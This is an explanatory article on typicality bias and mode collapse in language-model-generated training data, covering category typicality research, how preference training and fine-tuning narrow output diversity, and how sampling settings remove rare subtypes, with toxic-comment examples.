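# Typicality bias in training examples written by language models

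## Typical, atypical and borderline examples

A large language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue a passage word by word. Developers often use one to write training examples for a text classifier, such as toxic comments, student answers or clinical notes, instead of collecting them. The language model is called the generator, and the classifier trained on its examples is called the student. Natural data are examples that arose without the generator, in the setting where the student will be used. Generated data show typicality bias when, compared with natural data, they contain a larger share of texts that resemble most other members of the category and a smaller share that are unusual or open to dispute.

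Zhang and colleagues (2025) use "typicality bias" in a second sense, to mean human raters' tendency to score familiar text higher than unfamiliar text of equal quality. This tendency is one proposed cause of the skew in generated data, and "rater preference for typical text" is a less confusing name for it.

### From category description to trained student

Suppose a forum operator wants software to flag toxic comments. The operator describes the category, perhaps as "a hostile comment that would make people leave a discussion", and uses the description to write a prompt such as "Write a toxic comment that might appear under a news article." The text that the generator returns is labelled "toxic" because of the prompt, not because someone read it and judged it toxic. The operator uses a similar prompt to generate acceptable comments, which get the other label. After thousands of requests,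 a filter removes exact copies, fragments, and texts that a second model scores as a poor match for their label. The student, usually a much smaller model that is cheaper to run, trains on the rest.

In ordinary annotation, people label comments that already exist, in whatever proportions a forum's users produce them. When a developer requests an example of a named category (label-conditioned generation), the label comes first, and the mix of texts depends on the generator's probabilities, which need not match the forum's proportions. If 70% of toxic comments on the forum are open insults, but 95% of those in the generated set are, the set is skewed, even if every text is correctly labelled and reads well. The same set would not have this skew for a forum where 95% of toxic comments are open insults.

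### Graded membership

The psychologist Eleanor Rosch did most to show that some members of a category are better examples than others. In her 1975 study, 209 native English speakers rated 565 items in ten categories on a scale from 1 (a very good example) to 7 (a poor one). They rated robins and canaries as more typical birds than penguins and emus, and chairs and sofas as more typical furniture than clocks and vases. *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (Misra, Ettinger and Rayz, 2021) summarises how people's behaviour varies with typicality. People confirm that a robin is a bird faster than they confirm that a penguin is, and they learn a category sooner from typical members. They are also more likely to extend a new fact to all birds if they hear it about robins than if they hear it about penguins.

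A penguin is an atypical bird but clearly a bird, whereas it is unclear whether bookends are furniture. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, had thirty students decide in two separate sessions whether each of 540 items belonged to a named category. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and that a cucumber is not. They disagreed with each other about items of intermediate typicality, such as bookends, and many gave a different answer the second time.

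Whether typicality and membership rest on the same mental process is a matter of dispute. The psychologists Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith argued that they cannot, since a robin and a penguin are equally birds and yet differ in typicality. Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, replied that a single quantity, similarity to the category's prototype, could drive both. In his threshold model, typicality keeps rising with similarity *s*, while the probability that people accept an item as a member follows an S-shaped curve that flattens out near 0 and 1:

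M(s) = Φ((s − θ) / σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, θ is the similarity at which half of all judgments are positive, and σ sets the width of the uncertain region. Hampton fitted the model to the McCloskey and Glucksberg data, 482 items in 17 categories, and found it an excellent first approximation. Researchers studying training data don't need to settle the dispute, because both sides accept that typicality and degree of membership are different measurements.

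Three comments show the difference for toxicity. "You are a worthless idiot and everyone here hates you", addressed to a stranger, is a typical example. "The tourists have moved in next door, there goes the street" is atypical but clear on a forum whose regulars use "tourists" as a slur for an ethnic minority. "You absolute disgrace, I hope you lose every match this season", written under a friend's team photo, is borderline because competent moderators would disagree about whether to remove it. With invented values of θ = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, practically all judges would call the insult toxic at *s* = 0.9, about 98 percent would call the coded slur toxic at 0.7, and half would call the joke toxic at 0.5. The slur's score is halfway between the other two, but nearly as many judges would call it toxic as the insult.

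Hampton notes that for some concepts, typicality depends on closeness to an ideal as well as on resemblance to the average member. One of his examples is "bully", because the more hateful a person is, the more typical a bully they are. "Toxic comment" is plausibly the same kind of concept. The comment that best fits the idea of toxicity may then be extreme abuse, while the most common toxic comment on a real forum is a passing sneer. For training data, a typical example is one that shares most features with the other members, so a generated set of extreme abuse could match people's idea of toxicity and still be far from the forum's ordinary hostility.

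### Two different losses

If the generated set contains no coded slurs, the student model was trained on nothing that connects "tourists" with hostility, and it will probably label the comment acceptable with high confidence. Every moderator who knows the code would call that an error.

Now suppose the set has plenty of coded slurs but no hostile jokes between friends. The student was not trained on any case where the wording suggests abuse but the relationship suggests banter, so it is likely to rely on the wording and flag the joke. Some moderators would flag it too, but the student gives a firm verdict where people disagree, and its line between banter and abuse depends on which other examples happen to be in the set.

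Adding atypical examples does little to make up for missing borderline ones, and vice versa. A few hundred coded slurs, each labeled "toxic", would teach the student model about coded slurs but not about banter. Borderline comments need a richer label, such as the share of judges who call the comment toxic, because a single yes-or-no label discards the disagreement that makes them borderline.

Disagreement among raters is also an unreliable way to find borderline cases. In an earlier analysis of the same category data, *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* (1998), Hampton traced part of the departure from his curve to unfamiliarity, which affects typicality ratings. Unfamiliarity can affect labels in a similar way. If a moderator who doesn't know the code marks the "tourists" comment acceptable and a colleague who knows it marks the comment toxic, the recorded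 disagreement looks the same as one over the joke. Explaining the code resolves the disagreement over the "tourists" comment, but moderators still disagree about the joke after it is explained.

### Faults that look similar

A set of training examples can have typicality bias even when every label is correct, but trying to get more unusual examples can introduce wrong labels. In *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025) asked language models to list kinds of 187 everyday things in Italian, then searched for each answer in a large corpus of Italian web text. For the best model, Llama-3.1-70B, 82 percent of the answers appeared there at least once. The rest included a "white Scotch fir" and a "red California fir", trees that do not exist. Something missing from the corpus may still be real, but the invented firs show that an unusual output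 can fail to be a member of the category.

Near-duplicate text is also a different fault from typicality bias. A thousand rewordings of the "tourists" comment would be very repetitive but all atypical, while a set of open insults about a thousand different topics would contain only typical cases and still score well on most measures of variety.

Typicality bias also differs from model collapse, the degradation that occurs when developers repeatedly train a model on its own output or that of its predecessors. In model collapse, rare cases become rarer with each round of training. Typicality bias can appear in the first batch of examples from a generator trained entirely on human writing, and the student model trained on those examples may not generate text at all.

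### Typical, probable and clean

Much of the confusion in this area comes from treating typicality, probability and cleanness as the same property. A text's typicality depends on how it compares with other members of its category. Its probability is the product of the probabilities that a language model assigns to each word given the words before it. A text is clean if it is complete and has correct spelling and grammar.

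An example can be typical, clean or probable without being all three. "ur a worthles idiot evry1 h8s u" is as typical an insult as the same words spelled correctly, but it is not clean, and a model trained mostly on edited prose would give it a low probability. The "tourists" comment is clean and, because it consists of common words in a common order, quite probable as English, but it is atypical as a toxic comment. Length also affects probability. Each further word multiplies the total by a number no greater than one, so a long, ordinary insult can be far less probable than a short, strange one. Dividing by length removes that distortion but not the others.

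Low probability is poor evidence that a generator has found a useful atypical case, because a misspelling, a rare surname or a non-existent fir can be just as improbable.

### How closely text probability follows typicality

Misra and colleagues tested whether the probabilities language models assign to text follow human typicality ratings. If they do, "bird" should be more probable after "A robin is a" than after "A penguin is a". They measured the probability of the category word after openings like these for all 565 of Rosch's items. The rank correlation with the human ratings (1 for identical order, 0 for no relation) ranged from 0.24 to 0.41 across models. All models gave higher probabilities for typical items on average, but the gap was smaller than in the human ratings. A simple model that only counts sequences of up to five words did nearly as well as some of the smaller neural networks,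 which suggests that a good part of the effect comes from familiar phrasing rather than anything like a graded concept.

A harder test in the same paper used made-up properties. It measured the probability that models assigned to "All birds can dax" given "Robins can dax". After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to repeat phrases, the correlations were 0.27 to 0.45. Larger models did better on the simple sentences but hardly any better on the made-up properties. All of these models date from 2021 or before and are much smaller than current generators, so the exact figures may not carry over.

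Even these figures may overstate the link. Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2023), in *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models*, repeated the "robin is a bird" test on fifty variants of each model, each made by switching off a random tenth of the model's units. They found that single models overstated the effect. In categories that the training text covers well, typicality accounted for 10 to 25 percent of the variance in probability, with one older model excluded. The relation was weaker in categories with thin coverage. Training text has very little coverage of a slur known only to the regulars of one forum, so the relation may be weak there too.

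Oddly, in their results for models that write from left to right, as generators generally do, the variants agreed more closely on the less typical items. Roberts and colleagues speculate that people seldom write anything as obvious as "A sparrow is a bird". Misra and colleagues likewise point to a 2020 study of parents' speech by Bergey, Morris and Yurovsky, in which the adjectives that children heard mostly marked what was atypical about a thing. People write down what they think is worth mentioning, so text often leaves out the ordinary case.

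There is a further gap between these tests and generation. The tests measure the probability of the category given the item, whereas a developer who asks for an example of a bird draws on the probability of the item given the category. For a model with consistent probabilities, the two are related by

log p(item | category) = log p(category | item) + log p(item) − log p(category)

The last term is the same for every bird. The middle term is roughly how often the item appears in text. Roberts and colleagues found no correlation between that frequency and typicality in the training data of BERT, one of the models tested. If the same holds for larger corpora, frequency adds variation unrelated to typicality, and the probability of producing an item is a rougher guide to typicality than the published correlations suggest.

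Human ratings do not agree perfectly with each other either, so these correlations should not be judged against a maximum of 1. *Exploring Category Structure with Contextual Language Models and Lexical Semantic Networks* (Renner et al., 2023) compared Rosch's American ratings with British ones from 2005 and found average correlations of 0.66 for young adults and 0.57 for older adults. Compared with those figures, 0.41 is respectable, but 0.24 is still low.

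Asking a model for a typicality rating works better than reading its probabilities, at least for common categories. Pedrotti and colleagues cite earlier work in which ChatGPT's ratings correlated with human ones at 0.60 to 0.64. *Cross-Language Typicality Effects in a Multilingual Large Language Model* (Gupta, Haarer and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o-mini's ratings of items in eight categories with human data. The human data measured an item's typicality by the share of people who named it when listing members of the category. The correlation was 0.69 in English and 0.74 in French but only 0.17 in Portuguese, where the human data came from children. Judging the typicality of events looks harder. Of the 28 model set-ups in *Hey, guess what* (2026), only GPT-5.4 with step-by-step reasoning exceeded 0.4 on both measures of agreement with people about which events are typical.

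A model can also separate categories well without ranking their members by typicality as people do. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) examined embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent words, in more than forty models. Groupings based on the embeddings matched human categories far better than chance, but for most models the correlation with human typicality was below 0.2. This is only indirect evidence about what a model will write, because embeddings are not text probabilities.

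The output itself leans more clearly towards the typical. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) compared the words that people and models gave in response to a cue word. Human answers scored 38.4 on a measure of variability. With their probabilities unaltered, Mistral scored 14.5, Llama 6.8 and Qwen 1.4, and the models with the least varied answers generally gave the associations most typical of people. Word association differs from category membership, but typicality bias would produce the same pattern. A model that ranks individual items only loosely by typicality can still, over many requests, give the familiar answer far more often than a crowd of people would.

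## How preference training favours typical answers

Familiar answers are common in web text, so even a model that reproduced that text faithfully would give them often. But in the word-association comparison, models gave far less varied answers than people. One explanation is that the extra narrowing comes from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

That training starts from a base model, which has only learned to continue text. Developers first train it on sample requests paired with good answers (supervised fine-tuning). Next, in preference training, raters compare answers and the developers make the model more likely to produce the kind that raters prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they fit a reward model that predicts the raters' judgments and train the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the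 language model directly on the pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. Many recent models are also trained by reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

### From a familiar answer to a higher reward

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute much of mode collapse to the raters. They cite psychological findings that people like what they have met before, and that they take easily processed statements to be truer and better. Zhang and colleagues expect the same of raters, and write the reward for an answer *y* to a request *x* as

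r(x, y) = u(x, y) + α log p₀(y | x) + ε(x)

Here u is the answer's true usefulness, p₀ is its probability under the base model, used as a proxy for typicality, and ε is noise that depends only on the request. The weight α measures how strongly raters prefer typical text. If α is positive, the more probable of two equally useful answers gets the higher reward.

Developers don't usually maximise reward alone, because a model can drift into odd text that exploits the reward model's errors. They subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, here the base model:

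average reward − β × KL(p ‖ p₀)

The KL divergence is the average of log(p/p₀) over the trained model's answers. It is zero when the two models agree, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best solution. For a fixed request, setting the derivative with respect to each answer's probability to zero gives

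r(y) − β (log(p(y)/p₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

where λ keeps the probabilities summing to one. Solving for p(y) gives

p*(y) ∝ p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)

The trained model therefore keeps the base probabilities but multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward. When Zhang and colleagues insert their reward, the noise term cancels because it is the same for every answer, and the typicality term becomes another power of p₀:

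p*(y | x) ∝ p₀(y | x)^γ exp(u(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Among equally useful answers, the last factor is constant, so their probabilities are proportional to p₀ raised to the power γ. This sharpening exponent exceeds 1 whenever α is positive, much like lowering the sampling temperature for whole answers. If α is zero, equally useful answers keep their base-model proportions.

Rater preference works as a tie-breaker, so it matters most when a request has many acceptable answers. For example, an open insult and a coded slur both satisfy the request "Write a toxic comment".

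### What sharpening does to a rare subtype

Suppose the base model reproduces a forum's mix of toxic comments, with 70 percent open insults, 25 percent sarcastic sneers and 5 percent coded slurs, and that all three are equally useful answers. At γ = 2, preference training squares these shares to 0.49, 0.0625 and 0.0025, and dividing by their sum gives about 88, 11 and 0.5 percent. The ratio of open insults to coded slurs rises from 14:1 to 196:1. In a thousand generated comments, the number of coded slurs drops from about fifty to four or five.

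This calculation treats each subtype as a single answer, but the formula applies to individual texts. If a subtype with share *s* consists of *n* equally probable wordings, its sharpened share is proportional to n(s/n)^γ, so a subtype with many wordings gains less. If open insults had 14 times as many wordings as coded slurs, the ratio between them would stay at 14 to 1 for any γ. A rare subtype that people express in a few stock phrases could even gain share. The 88/11/0.5 split therefore illustrates the mechanism and is not a prediction of a real generator's output.

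### The test on HelpSteer

HelpSteer is a public dataset with separate ratings for an answer's correctness and its overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues selected 6,874 pairs of answers that responded to the same request and had equal correctness scores. For each answer, they computed the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word) under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM-4.5. They fitted a logistic regression that used the difference in log-probability to predict which answer was rated more helpful.

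The coefficient, their estimate of α, was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM. Each additional standard deviation in log-probability multiplied a response's odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating by 1.42 with Llama and 1.47 with GLM. When they used all 28,283 pairs and controlled for correctness statistically, the estimates fell to 0.46 and 0.49, still well above zero.

Two equally correct answers can still differ in clarity, completeness or tone, and the clearer one may also be more probable. The regression's α therefore includes any part of helpfulness that varies with probability but not with correctness. The result shows that raters rewarded probable text beyond its correctness, but not that they did so because it was familiar.

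Zhang and colleagues also checked four other preference datasets against five base models. The models assigned the preferred answer the higher likelihood 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. This is weaker evidence, because most of these datasets have no separate correctness score, and better answers may also be more probable. GPT-4, not people, rated the answers in one of the datasets, UltraFeedback.

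### Why the fitted weight does not give an exponent

Putting α = 0.57 straight into γ = 1 + α/β, with β = 0.1 chosen only for illustration, would give γ = 6.7, and 99.9 percent of the toxic comments in the example would be open insults.

But the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer, while the regression used the average per token. If raters respond to the average, the exponent for an answer of L tokens is 1 + α/(βL). With the same α and β, the exponent for a 200-token answer is about 1.03, and the mix barely changes, becoming 70.8, 24.5 and 4.7 percent. For a 20-token comment the exponent is about 1.29, which cuts the coded slurs to 2.6 percent. The same fitted weight could therefore mean near-total collapse or almost no change, depending on whether raters respond to the whole-answer log-probability or the per-token average.

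The units are also a problem, because the regression measures α in log-odds of a higher HelpSteer rating, while the reward model behind a particular generator may use a different scale. β is meaningful only relative to that scale, and outsiders rarely know its value for commercial generators. The formula for γ also does not apply to training without a penalty. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) report in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that the developers of the open Olmo 3 models used no penalty in the final reinforcement-learning stage of the Think version.

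### Diversity before and after preference training

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, compared models with and without preference training. They used five pairs of open models with seven billion parameters to simulate populations of people, either by raising the temperature or by adding a persona or other text to the prompt. In one task, 150 simulated people named the colour they associated with each of 199 words, such as "chalk" or "obligation". Each person answered twice, which separates differences between people from one person's inconsistency. The second task asked which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third, and a clustering model estimated the probability that the population held more than one concept of each word. In earlier human data, that probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians.

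None of the ten models matched human diversity, and the preference-trained model in each pair was generally less diverse than the other. This fits Zhang and colleagues' account but does not separate the effect of human taste from other causes. In four of the five pairs, an AI system supplied the preferences. The fifth pair compared the Llama 2 base model with its chat version, which had also gone through supervised fine-tuning.

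Measuring diversity after each stage of training separates the causes better. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the poems written by Tulu 3, an open model built on Llama 3.1 70B, differed in meaning. Karouzos and colleagues tested three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, with 16 outputs per prompt. The table gives the share of the base model's diversity that remained after each stage.

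| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, poems | 46% | 24% | not shown | Zhang and colleagues |
| Olmo 3 Think | 38% | 34% | 38% | Karouzos and colleagues |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% | Karouzos and colleagues |
| Olmo 3 RL-Zero | no such stage | no such stage | 93% | Karouzos and colleagues |

Tulu lost more than half of its original diversity during supervised fine-tuning, which uses no preference pairs. DPO then halved what was left, as the rater account would predict. In Olmo 3 Think, nearly all the loss came during supervised fine-tuning.

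The fine-tuning data may explain why the two Olmo versions differ. The Think version learned from reasoning written by only two other models, whereas the Instruct version learned from a broader set of sources. Instruct started from the already narrowed Think model and regained a median of 40 percent of the lost diversity before DPO reduced it again. The two datasets differ in other ways too, so Karouzos and colleagues claim only that the stage at which diversity is lost varies with the data. This stage also varies between studies. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) cites a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it.

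Rater preference could still indirectly cause a loss at the first stage. If the models that wrote the fine-tuning answers had themselves gone through preference training, their output could pass on the raters' taste. Even so, the assistant's own preference training would not explain the whole difference between it and a base model.

Some of the lost variety was also undesirable, because it came from incorrect answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38 percent of the drop in diversity remained on MBPP, a set of programming problems, and 83 percent remained on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. A generator can therefore become less diverse by no longer writing invalid examples, without losing any valid ones.

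On story prompts, the Think model's variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 on one measure, while its variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Sharpening alone does not explain this well, because it should favour particular wordings as well as particular plots. Developers who check a generated dataset for repeated phrases could miss the loss of variety in meaning.

### One answer where the prompt asks for many

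Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to draw from stated distributions, 200 times for each one. When asked to choose uniformly among the numbers 1 to 5, it gave the same number in 94.3 percent of calls. When asked to give A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent, it always gave A. When the researchers swapped the percentages, it switched to B, so the output depended on the instruction.

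The model behaved similarly without a list of options. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78 percent of calls. When the prompt ruled out 42, it gave 37 in 52 percent of calls. For the stated distributions, its most probable answer was from about 40 times to several million times as probable as the next.

These results look like extreme sharpening, but the formula does not easily produce them. A uniform distribution stays uniform at any exponent, so the base model must already favour one number. If it gave that number a probability of 30 percent and the other four 17.5 percent each, γ would have to be nearly 8 to raise the 30 percent to 94 percent. Supervised fine-tuning might produce the same concentration by teaching the model that each request has one best answer.

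Jang and colleagues compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions to see where the problem arises. They measured total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move for the outputs to match the target. The average distance rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral 7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5 7B after instruction tuning. According to public descriptions, Mistral's developers used supervised fine-tuning without RLHF, so the effect can occur without preference training.

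Preference training may still add to typicality bias. In the older OLMo 2 family, the distance rose from 0.24 for the base model to 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. More training in general does not seem to be the cause, because a version of Qwen2.5 with much extra training on code, but no instruction tuning, scored 0.17, which is slightly lower, and so better, than its base model.

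The researchers also varied the strength of the fine-tuning by scaling the change it made to the model's weights. OLMo 2's distance was 0.24 with none of the supervised update, 0.32 with the full update and 0.41 with 125 percent of it. This is better causal evidence than a comparison of finished models, but it points to instruction tuning as a whole rather than to the raters' taste.

The failure also appears outside artificial choices. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o descriptions of survey respondents and had it answer the same question 50 times as each respondent. For 57 percent of respondent-question pairs, the answer never changed. Yet the model could describe the overall distribution of responses in a single call much more accurately than its separate answers matched it, and some remedies use this ability.

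Training data is at risk when an operator puts the desired mix in the prompt and requests one comment per call. If the model treats "5 percent coded slurs" as it treated the 70/30 choice, the coded slurs may never appear. Jang and colleagues tested numbers, letters and survey options, though, which allow far less variation than a generated comment.

### Favourites that are rare in natural text

Pure sharpening can only strengthen what the base model already favours. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, found favourites that sharpening alone doesn't seem to explain. They asked four current models for 20,000 stories with simple prompts such as "Write a story". A lighthouse appeared in 51 percent of the stories, and a character called Elias in 26.5 percent. The name "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent in these stories as in a corpus of contemporary novels, and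 it was also rare in the web text used to train Olmo 3.

Hamilton and Mimno then searched the stories used in Olmo 3's later training. Only 3,053 of 78,958 contained any of the eleven words that dominate the generated stories. The share containing one of these words was 3.0 percent in the supervised data, 8.0 percent in the DPO data and 10.9 percent in the reinforcement-learning data. These percentages describe the training stories, not the model's output after each stage, but they suggest that a small set of stories in the later stages had a disproportionate effect.

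The formula can accommodate part of this. In practice, the reference model in the penalty is often the one produced by supervised fine-tuning. If so, the optimal probabilities of equally useful answers are proportional to that model's probabilities multiplied by p₀^(α/β), and any favourites it has acquired carry over. But the reason Elias became a favourite in the first place must then come from the later data. The lighthouse stories are also a real example of output that is very repetitive yet atypical of natural text.

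Reinforcement learning can also narrow a model's answers without biased raters or unusual training data. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) considers the case where every correct answer earns the same reward. The model learns from its own samples, so a solution method with a small early lead appears more often, receives more reinforcement and extends its lead. Rare methods appear less and less, and the training signal that could revive them approaches zero. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the pressure towards collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, and finds that the KL penalty only opposes that pressure.

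This is consistent with the algebra of Zhang and colleagues, which describes the best possible end point of training. With α = 0, that end point preserves the base model's proportions among equally useful answers, but actual training may never reach it. Because the most common answers are more probable from the start, the feedback loop could narrow the range of answers in much the same way as biased raters would.

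The loop is not always strong, however. RL-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, kept 93 percent of its diversity on average.

### Models that vary too much

All these mechanisms push towards less variety, but instruction-tuned models can also be more varied than the data they should match. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) measured variety with collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical. For long outputs such as programs, they used average similarity instead. They divided the model's value by the target data's to get a ratio R, which is above 1 when the model varies too little (collapse) and below 1 when it varies too much (over-dispersion).

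In the toxic-comment example, the natural mix has a collision probability of 0.7² + 0.25² + 0.05² = 0.555. Sharpening at γ = 2 raises it to 0.79, so R is about 1.4. A generator that wrote each subtype equally often would have a collision probability of 0.333 and an R of 0.6. It would write far too many coded slurs, which is the reverse of typicality bias.

The study covered four small instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Qwen families. Whether their answers were more or less varied than people's depended on both the model and the dataset. On three large social surveys, three of the four models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9 before any further training. On CodeNet, a collection of human solutions to programming tasks, the ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models wrote more varied programs than people did.

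Skobelev and colleagues also asked whether supervised fine-tuning has a built-in direction. For a target distribution p, they split the expected ratio over repeated training runs into

E[R] = 1 + (variance + ‖b‖² + 2 p·b) / C(p)

where C(p) is the target's collision probability and b is the average error in the model's probabilities. The variance between runs and the squared error can only raise the ratio. The last term can have either sign. It is negative when the model gives too little probability to the target's commonest answers, as the generator with equal shares does. There it equals −0.44, which outweighs the squared error of 0.22 and leaves the ratio at 0.6.

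They trained small models on artificial languages with known probabilities, 100 models at each of 100 dataset sizes, and found errors in both directions. Supervised fine-tuning on a limited sample therefore need not cause collapse, and a tuned generator cannot be assumed to be under-dispersed. The account of Zhang and colleagues could still be right, because a taste that raters share would not average out as the number of preference pairs grew.

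A ratio of 1 also does not prove a good match, because the measure captures how concentrated the outputs are but not which kinds of example they contain. If the generator wrote 70 percent coded slurs and 5 percent open insults, its collision probability would still be 0.555.

### How far the causal claim holds

HelpSteer raters favoured text to which base models assign high probability, even when correctness was equal. If a reward contains such a preference, the distribution that maximises the penalised reward is more concentrated than the reference model's. Diversity also often falls during preference training, although in some models most of the loss comes earlier. This evidence supports a narrower claim than that of the ICML 2026 version of *Verbalized Sampling*, which gives the raters' preference "a central role in mode collapse".

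The claim that raters' taste causes the fall is an inference, since the feedback loop in reinforcement learning or the content of the preferred answers could produce the same drop. Nor can anyone calculate γ for a working generator from the HelpSteer coefficient. A more direct test would be to train two copies of one model on the same preference data, with the probability bonus removed from the reward for one of them. If raters' taste is the cause, that copy should stay closer to the base model's proportions among equally good answers.

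Applying these results to training data is a further inference. They show that a generator can lose variety when producing poems, stories, survey answers and random numbers, but they don't show how many coded slurs it will write when asked for toxic comments.

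## How sampling settings, label prompts and filters remove unusual cases

Preference training is only one reason a generator may rarely write a coded slur. The operator also chooses how to draw words from the generator's probabilities, how to word the request and which texts to discard. Each choice can remove unusual comments, even if the generator's probabilities match the forum's.

### Temperature and cutoffs

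A generator writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability p(w) to every token w in its vocabulary, and a sampling rule picks one. The temperature T changes the probabilities before the draw:

p_T(w) = p(w)^(1/T) / Σ p(v)^(1/T)

The sum runs over all tokens v and makes the new probabilities add up to one. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. Lower values shift probability towards tokens that were already likely, and higher values make the probabilities more even.

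Top-p sampling cuts off the end of the list instead. It ranks the tokens by probability and keeps the smallest set S, starting from the top, whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold:

p′(w) = p(w) / Σ p(v) for w in S, with the sum over S, and p′(w) = 0 for all other tokens

Two similar rules are top-k, which keeps the k most probable tokens, and min-p, which keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's.

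Suppose a single draw decides the type of toxic comment, with the forum's probabilities of 70 percent for open insults, 25 percent for sneers and 5 percent for coded slurs. A temperature of 0.7 changes these to about 80, 18 and 2 percent. Top-p at 0.9 removes coded slurs entirely, because insults and sneers already add up to 95 percent. Min-p at 0.1 also removes them, because its cutoff is a tenth of the highest probability, or 7 percent. An operator who only lowers the temperature can still collect coded slurs by requesting more comments, but with either cutoff, no number of requests will produce one.

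These settings act on the mix that training produces. If preference training has sharpened that mix with γ = 2, a temperature of T = 0.7 raises the total exponent to about 2.9, and coded slurs fall to about 0.05 percent of comments, or one in 2,000.

### One token at a time

Those figures are exact only if a single token decides the subtype. Temperature acts on each token in turn, which is different from sharpening whole texts. Suppose that 60 percent of toxic comments begin with "You" and continue with one of ten equally probable insults, while 40 percent begin with "The" and continue with a single stock phrase about tourists. T = 0.5 squares the probabilities, so the first draw favours "You" by 0.36 to 0.16 and the share of insults rises to 69 percent.

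Squaring the probabilities of whole comments has the opposite effect. Each insult falls from 0.06 to 0.0036, so the ten together have 0.036, compared with 0.16 for the stock phrase, and the share of insults drops to 18 percent. The two results differ because token-level temperature rescales the probabilities after every token, regardless of how many ways the sentence could continue. T = 2 would exactly reverse sharpening at γ = 2 in the single-draw example, but generally not over a whole comment.

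When a cutoff removes a token at any position, it also rules out every text that needs that token there. "The" is a common first word and would probably pass the cutoff, but "tourists" might not pass as the second. *To Burst or Not to Burst* (Sasse, Sarioglu Kayi and colleagues, 2024) measures this effect with "recoverability", the share of a text's tokens that a given sampling rule could have produced. If each token of a 20-token comment had an independent 95 percent chance of passing the cutoff, the generator could produce only 36 percent of such comments. People regularly use tokens to which a language model assigns low probability, so the model cannot generate some human texts at common settings.

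### The distance from human text

Sasse and colleagues also measured how much generated text differs from human text at different settings. They used two models with 13 billion parameters: LLaMA, a base model, and Vicuna, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned for chat. They sampled 10,000 texts from each of six sources, including news stories, Wikipedia and Twitter, and had the models continue each text from its opening words.

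For each of several measures, such as average token probability and repetitiveness, they compared the distribution in human text with that in generated text. The distance between the two is the largest gap between their cumulative distributions, which is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't overlap. The table gives averages over all sources and measures.

| Sampling setting | Vicuna (chat) | LLaMA (base) |
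|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.723 | 0.699 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 0.696 | 0.587 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 0.638 | 0.294 |
| Top-k, k = 30 | 0.642 | 0.477 |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 0.634 | 0.420 |
| Top-p, 0.9 | 0.630 | 0.347 |
| Top-p, 0.99 | 0.599 | 0.259 |
| Burst sampling | 0.512 | 0.504 |

Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 0.9 more than halved the base model's distance from human text but reduced that of the chat model, Vicuna, by only 12 percent. Sasse and colleagues suggest that Vicuna concentrates more of its probability on the few most likely tokens. If so, looser settings have little effect because the less likely tokens start with almost no probability.

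The researchers' own method, burst sampling, forces some improbable tokens into the text. It groups tokens by rank (the top ten, the next ninety and so on), picks each group as often as its tokens appear in human text, and draws a token from that group. This brought Vicuna's output closer to human text than any other setting did. With LLaMA, it did worse than most settings, and the text scored 0.604 for fluency, compared with 0.782 for human text.

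For both models, the text generated at T = 0.5 scored highest for fluency, above the human originals, but was also the furthest from human writing. An operator who sensibly chose the temperature that gave the most fluent text would therefore have made the output less like human writing.

These distances describe wording, and several of the measures depend directly on token probability, which the sampling settings are designed to change. They don't measure whether the generated text contained fewer unusual members of any category.

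### Why rare tokens are hard to recover

Newer models still give narrow answers. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 repeatedly names Valparaíso, Chile, when asked for a random city. Based on tests of 14 models, the paper attributes the loss of diversity to two faults in the next-token probabilities.

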